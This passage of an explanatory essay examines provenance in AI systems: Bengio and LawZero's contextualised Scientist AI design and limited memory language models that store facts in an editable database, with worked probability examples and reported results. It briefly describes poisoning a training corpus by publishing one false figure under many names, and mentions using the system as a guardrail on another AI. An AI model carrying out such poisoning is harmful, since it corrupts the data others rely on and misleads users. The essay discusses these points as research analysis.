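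Suppose X is the claim that an obscure solvent boils at 112 °C, and its prior probability is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Website A would state X with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Finding X on website A therefore multiplies the odds by eight:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. Website B, which is equally reliable, also states X. If B reached the figure independently, the odds rise by another factor of eight, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If B copies A, it would repeat X whether or not X is true, so the factor is $1/1$ and the probability stays at 67%.

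Usually nobody knows whether B copied. If the chance was even before anyone saw B's page, the factor for B is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.9}{0.55} \approx 1.64$$

and the probability of X comes to 77%. The agreement also raises the probability that B copied from 50% to 64%, because copying guarantees agreement. A misprint on both pages would raise it much further.

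This handles double counting better than a rule that discards every source of unknown origin, because it gives such sources partial credit, but the system needs a good estimate of the chance of copying. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat, and write that the contextualised dataset would have no such problem, because each repetition would only improve the model's understanding of the people who say so. That claim seems too strong, because if ten websites repeated one guess about the solvent and the system took them for independent sources, the odds in favour of X would reach about 270 million to one. Dates can show which page came first, but not whether one page copied another.

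An attacker could exploit this by publishing the same false figure under ten names. Bengio and colleagues say that contextualisation gives partial protection against such poisoning, because the false claim still has to compete with other explanations of the data. Their analysis does not cover deliberately manipulated datasets.

### Whether the latent variable means "true"

When many people have written X, the latent variable that explains this could be "X is true" or "most people believe X", and the second may explain it better. The two usually agree, but for a common misconception only the second is true. A system that had learned the second variable would answer a factual query with popular opinion, and its output would not show which variable it had learned.

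Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect a variable to take on its intended meaning. Beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes the underlying fact should better predict what people write than one that starts from their opinions. One fact can explain claims by many authors in many languages, along with any measurements. It must also be consistent with other facts, whereas people's claims can contradict each other. A variable with the wrong meaning would therefore tend to give a less compact explanation of the data.

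These arguments are plausible for boiling points, where the corpus contains measurements, but weaker for subjects where nearly all the evidence is people's opinions. Bengio and colleagues call them premises that need testing, and suggest asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, or checking whether the answer stays the same when the claim is paraphrased and translated. When an audience member asked Bengio in 2025 which part of the programme might be hardest, he named drift in the meaning of latent variables and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested comparing their meanings with what a normal language model would say. That might catch a gross misreading, but the normal model may well have learned the same popular misconception.

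### The Predictor, the Explainer and the trace

One of the two trained components is the Predictor, written $Q$, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its training has to start from random weights, because a pretrained language model would bring in everything it had learned from unmarked text.

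The Explainer proposes latent statements that might bear on a query. It doesn't decide whether they are true, since the Predictor assigns their probabilities. For the solvent, the steps might go as follows:

1. Someone asks whether the solvent boils at 112 °C.
2. The Explainer proposes the statement "Website B copied website A".
3. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 64%. It gives X a probability of 67% if B copied and 94% if B did not.
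4. The system repeatedly samples whether B copied, using the 64%, and averages the resulting probabilities for X. With enough samples, the average approaches $0.64 \times 0.67 + 0.36 \times 0.94 \approx 0.77$.

The system can return its answer along with the proposed statements, which serve as an explanation trace. A reader who knew that B had done its own measurement could see where the estimate went wrong.

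Such a trace is better evidence than a model's later account of its own reasoning, because the probabilities in the trace are used in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would also penalise an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, because its probabilities would be inconsistent with one another. This incentive doesn't guarantee that any particular trace is sound. They accept that the network might hold knowledge it can't express as statements, so the trace could leave out something that mattered. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, in which case there is no trace.

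Even a sound trace shows only part of where an answer came from. It shows that the answer depended on a 64% chance of copying, but not how the Predictor's weights produced that figure. In Doyle's terms, the trace gives the conclusion an in-list, the beliefs that support it, but records no justifications for the beliefs on that list.

### The prior has no source

The 20% prior in the solvent example didn't come from any record. If it had been 2%, the same two independent websites would have raised the probability of X to only 57%, instead of 94%. The records are identical in both cases, so someone who inspected every source still wouldn't know why the system believed X or doubted it.

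Bengio and colleagues want a broad and neutral prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. In his talk, Bengio assumed a "fairly uninformed flat prior". It can't be literally flat over all the causal models in the paper, because there are infinitely many and no probability distribution can give them all the same positive probability. Some models have to start with a higher probability than others. Favouring short descriptions is a reasonable way to choose which, but the length of a description depends on the language someone chooses to write it in.

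Their main reply is that the accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation. They require the prior to give every causal model some probability, so that evidence can eventually favour the right one, and they accept that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong. Thousands of records would probably overwhelm any sensible prior about the boiling point of ethanol, but the prior could determine the answer for a compound that only two pages mention.

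A prior comes before all the observations in the dataset, so none of them could be its source. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, documents did produce the belief, but nobody recorded which ones. The accurate label for a prior is "assumed by the designers", and the designers could at least publish what they assumed.

### Deciding what counts as an observation

Contextualisation requires deciding which sentences enter the dataset as facts. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues state the requirements for this process but do not provide an algorithm. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, a language model would probably have to do much of the sorting, and its pretrained beliefs would then influence which sentences it classified as measurements.

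If the process stores a real measurement as someone's claim, the system loses some confidence. Storing a false claim as an observation is much worse, because the posterior then gives that claim a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The system would have to attribute any contrary readings to something else, such as a faulty thermometer, as Doyle's program did when the laboratory agent entered a misremembered boiling point as a premise.

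Storing doubtful sentences as communication acts is therefore the right default, but the published examples are looser than the definition. The paper offers "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero includes the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but people reached them by weighing a great deal of evidence, not through a single measurement, a computation or a proof. Elsewhere the paper says that scientific theories that people communicate should count as communication acts, so it isn't clear whether such statements are verified facts or communication acts.

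Real measurements are also hard to classify. LawZero's other example of a factual statement is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, 55.9 °F. A training corpus would normally contain that figure because a weather service or newspaper published it, so it looks like a communication act. The definition requires a source, venue and time for communication acts but does not mention them for factual observations. A developer who followed only the definition could therefore have no source for the records that the system can never doubt. Requiring a source for these records too would be easy, and an auditor would need it.

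An audience member asked Bengio how the process would establish what is true when so much on the internet is false. He replied that developers would use factual syntax only where they knew the truth, and would secure the collection process so that text attributed to a web page came from that page. Securing collection protects the record of what appeared on the page, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a temperature listed there came from a working thermometer.

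The paper proposes data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations, and more caution or abstention where errors are possible. Abstention is little help against a false statement already entered as a fact, because the system would be certain of it. Bengio and colleagues also do not rule out attacks on the contextualising process itself.

### From a recorded source to one prediction

Suppose contextualisation worked perfectly, and the dataset contained five thousand correctly attributed statements that ethanol boils at about 78 °C. The Predictor might give that claim a probability of 0.99. Its output would still be a single number, with no list of the statements that produced it.

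With an exact posterior, someone could trace what website B's record contributed in the solvent example by deleting it and recalculating, which would lower the probability from 94% to 67%. But the Predictor only approximates that posterior with trained weights, so finding one record's contribution would again require retraining or an influence estimate.

A user can't get around this by asking the Predictor to suppose that website B never stated X. The dataset records that B did, so the posterior gives the supposition a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on it is undefined. The user could ask whether website B stated X, and a good Predictor would answer with near certainty. But it would be recalling the source from its weights, with the same limits as when models recall titles learned through document identifiers.

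The effect of a page that arrives with a query is easier to trace. The design requires new documents to be contextualised before they reach the Predictor, so the laboratory agent could supply "This page states that the solvent boils at 112 °C" as context and compare the probability of X with and without that statement. If the probability rose from 20% to 67%, the agent could accurately record that the page had changed the estimate by that much, though the initial 20% would remain unexplained.

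Bengio and colleagues treat the gap between the Predictor and the exact posterior as a problem of accuracy. They define a failure of caution as a case where the Predictor assigns a high probability but the posterior probability is lower, for example more than 95% against less than 90%. They prove that such cases become rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries people actually ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. In practice they recommend safety margins and abstention. A well-calibrated answer would be valuable, but calibration doesn't show which records the answer is based on.

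### Progress towards a working system

LawZero appears not to have published any experiment on contextualised training. The July 2026 paper leaves testing contextualisation empirically to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the project as underway, with plans to evaluate each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system would first be used as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

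Bengio and colleagues suggest training a pretrained language model further on contextualised data with the Scientist AI objective, then comparing its accuracy and safety with those of an ordinary model. This would cost less than training from scratch, and could show whether distinguishing observations from claims improves a model's judgement of what is true. It would be a poor test of whether a model can track where its beliefs come from, because the model would start with all the unattributed beliefs that contextualisation is meant to prevent.

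## Keeping facts in a database instead of the weights

Contextualisation would attach a source to every training record, but the Predictor's weights would still blend the records. A limited memory language model instead learns during pretraining to look up facts in a database, where a developer can read, correct or delete each one. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduced the design.

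An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), uses Napoleon as an example to explain which knowledge should move out of the weights. It is common knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere, and this helps a model with text about anyone. His mother's name and the date and town of his birth are specific to him, so they can go in the database.

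Older systems also added an external store, but left more knowledge in the weights. kNN-LM adds retrieval to an ordinary trained model. It finds passages that resemble the current text and mixes the words that followed in those passages into the model's predictions. The weights keep everything learned in pretraining. RETRO retrieves passages during pretraining too, but its weights can still memorise facts. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits it with matching larger models. SILO keeps some sources out of pretraining and supplies them only through retrieval, so its weights hold only what it learned from the other sources.

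### How the training works

Zhao and colleagues define a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769". They trained their models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages by inserting a lookup call before each value.
2. A smaller model, trained briefly on these examples, scored the calls, and the researchers discarded the 10% with the highest error. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its calls relied on details that came later in the text.
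3. A model with 8 billion weights learned from the remaining examples and marked the full corpus. Its calls supplied a database of 54.6 million facts.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the marked text, leaving the looked-up values out of the loss, which is the error that training reduces.

For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

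where $m_t$ is 0 for a looked-up value and for the marker that closes the call, and 1 for everything else.

A marked sentence might read "Ethanol boils at about (look up: ethanol, boiling point → 78 °C) 78 °C". Training ignores the first "78 °C", which is inside the call, so it never rewards the model for producing that figure from memory. The second one counts, but the model can get it right by copying the first. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes the weights, so training mostly teaches the model to write the query and use the result.

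### From a training page to an answer

The format has no place for a source, but every fact comes from a known page, so a developer could add one. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe a successor that links each entry to its source document and copies the value from it word for word. With a source field, the boiling point of ethanol would pass through these stages:

| Stage | Content |
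|---|---|
| Training page | "Properties of Common Solvents": "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C" |
| Database entry | Ethanol; boiling point; 78 °C; source: "Properties of Common Solvents" |
| Query that the model writes | Ethanol, boiling temperature |
| Result | 78 °C (the program also copies the source to the log) |
| Answer | "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C" |

A program compares the meaning of the query with the meanings of the entries and returns the closest entry, or "unknown" if none is close enough. The query therefore doesn't have to match an entry exactly.

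An entry could also list every page that gives the figure, much as de Kleer's labels list alternative sets of assumptions. If one chemistry website proved unreliable, a developer could remove it from all entries in a single step and delete any entry left without a source.

The source field shows only that a page stated the figure, and even that can be wrong if the marking model makes a mistake. If the page lists 87 °C as a common student error, the model could store 87 °C as a fact with a correct link to the page. Feldman and colleagues checked 790 annotations and found that 76% were fully correct. The most common error was marking something that wasn't a real fact.

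The model can also write something other than what the database returns. Zhao and colleagues print a generated biography of the footballer Ko Itakura in which the model queried the database for the manager who had made him a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". A log that credited each statement to the lookup before it would record a false source for that name, though a program could catch the error by comparing the model's answer with the returned value.

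### Accuracy with and without the database

Zhao and colleagues trained four models, with 124 to 382 million weights, and an ordinary version of each on the same text. The lookups reduced perplexity by 1.98 on average, and from 7.7 to 6.3 for the largest model. This comparison somewhat favors the models with lookups, because the test triggered lookups at the marked positions, which signaled that a fact was coming. The table gives factual accuracy as a percentage.

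| Model | Claims in biographies | Completing a statement | Questions on rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model came close to one 18 times its size on two tests and easily beat it on the third. Memory limits help explain this. *KARLA* (2026) cites research estimating that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the 382-million-weight model can store 764 million bits, or 14 for each fact in the database. Picking one of the database's 16.2 million distinct values takes about 24 bits if all are equally likely. Common values such as "American" need fewer bits, but the model probably still couldn't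 memorise its database.

The large drop without the database shows that the model relies on it, but not how many facts masking kept out of the weights. Comparison with an ordinary model is a better measure of that. Without its database, the masked model scored 38.5% on completing statements, against 52.0% for the ordinary model. On biographies the gap was only about a point, because a small model memorises few such facts anyway. Feldman and colleagues also found a small gap on trivia questions, where their 360-million-weight model scored 6.0% without its database and an ordinary one scored 7.5%. After training on much more text, the scores were 9.2% and 18.6%, so masking made more difference once there was more to memorise.

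Well-known facts are especially hard to keep out of the weights. In the same check of annotations, the marking models missed 19 of 723 facts. If 5,000 pages gave ethanol's boiling point and the marking models missed it at that rate, about 130 mentions would enter training unmasked. Lu and Zhang's small model recalled most facts after about a hundred exposures. A model trained on these pages might therefore learn the boiling point anyway, while a fact that appeared on only three pages would probably stay out.

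### Deleting or changing a fact

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on facts about 200 fictitious authors. They removed the entries for 5% of the questions without retraining the model. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never learned those facts ($p = 0.70$ for the 382-million-weight model).

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) examined the same model over 12,228 deletions, one fact at a time. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. This may understate what the weights hold, because in the paper's example the disabled lookup returned "unknown", and a model trained to use what it looks up would tend to repeat that.

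With lookups enabled, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases using the original database, and in 13.6% using small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-duplicates. For example, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry gave it as the seat of the country's government, and the model used that. When the nearest remaining entry was about the largest city, the model answered "New York City". Deleting a fact can therefore lead the model to give a false answer when it would be better to admit that it doesn't know.

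Raeesi and Roed treat the surviving answers as incomplete deletion. That is right for privacy, but for retraction it depends on the sources. If the second entry came from an independent page, the answer should survive, as Doyle's program keeps a belief that has another justification. If both entries came from the same faulty page, both should be deleted. A source field would show which case applies.

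Low leakage also makes deletion a better test of where an answer came from. Removing a passage from an ordinary model's prompt often reveals little, because the model may still produce the answer from its weights. If the laboratory agent's model stopped giving an obscure solvent's boiling point after someone deleted the solvent's database entry, the answer almost certainly depended on that entry.

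Changing an entry can also change conclusions that depend on it. On questions that required several linked facts, some of them altered, the 382-million-weight model answered 69.6% correctly using the edited database. The best earlier method scored 61.8% with a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues call the 69.6% an upper bound because they used the benchmark's own correct database. They had also trained the model on similar questions beforehand.

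### What has to stay in the weights

Feldman and colleagues told the marking model to leave out dictionary definitions, simple deductions and anything an educated adult would know. One of their examples is that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. So the boiling point of water would stay in the weights, but ethanol's would probably go in the database.

Moving only the hardest facts into a database makes sense for accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues moved out the half of the facts that an ordinary model found hardest to learn, accuracy on biographies rose from 10.1% to 26.1% in their 176-million-weight model. Moving the rest added only 4.5 points. For provenance, however, the easy facts need records just as much. A developer could also move easy facts, such as the boiling point of water, but this would require more lookups.

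Other knowledge can't be moved into the database at all. To turn "When will the ethanol start to boil?" into a query about a boiling point, the model has to know what the words mean. Putting a dictionary in the database wouldn't help, because the model would need to understand the definitions. The database could also store a rule of inference, such as that vapour at a liquid's boiling point probably comes from that liquid, but applying the rule to batch 12 is itself an inference. Storing a second rule about how to apply the first wouldn't help, because the model would have to apply that rule too.

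The weights also determine what the model looks up. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *Mary's Ankle*, Feldman and colleagues' model looked up the year, the genre and the director, but never the screenwriter. In a test of 1,399 questions, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

Finding a relevant record is harder still. Of 45 wrong answers that Feldman and colleagues examined, 32 followed a lookup that returned the wrong result, 12 lacked the necessary lookup, and only one came from misusing a correct result. Some of the questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but the question was about a different book with the same title.

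These choices can lead an agent to a wrong conclusion even if every fact has a source. Suppose the laboratory agent sees that batch 12 distilled at 78 °C, looks up ethanol, and concludes that the batch is pure. It never looks up the mixture of ethanol and water that boils at almost the same temperature. The record would correctly cite the thermometer and the solvent page, but it wouldn't show that the decision to consider only pure ethanol came from the weights.

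### What the traceability costs

The lookups seem to do little harm to general ability, though the evidence is limited. On five tests of language and common sense, Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model averaged 37.8%, and the ordinary version averaged 37.7%. Guessing would score 30.7%, so a loss of ability could easily go unnoticed. Feldman and colleagues' result is more convincing. When trained on more varied web text, their model averaged 55.1% and an ordinary one averaged 55.0%.

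Training the model with the database took 1.72 times as much computation as training the ordinary model. Marking the corpus brought the total to about 3.2 times as much, though other developers could reuse the marked text. The finished model also took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary one to write each token.

Making an agent's queries readable can also reduce its accuracy. The model of Zhao and colleagues writes its queries in words, which an auditor can read. The newer model searches with a list of numbers from its last layer, so an auditor can read the result but not the query. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that wrote its queries as ordinary questions. It scored 7.5% on a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 21.7% for the version with unreadable queries. For an agent that must account for its beliefs, the readable version may still be preferable on subjects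 where its lookups are reliable.

The separation might not hold in a model large enough to run a capable agent. Larger models probably need fewer exposures to learn a fact, so each mention that the marking process missed would matter more. The agent might then look up the boiling point of ethanol and write 78 °C, when its weights would have given the same answer without the lookup.
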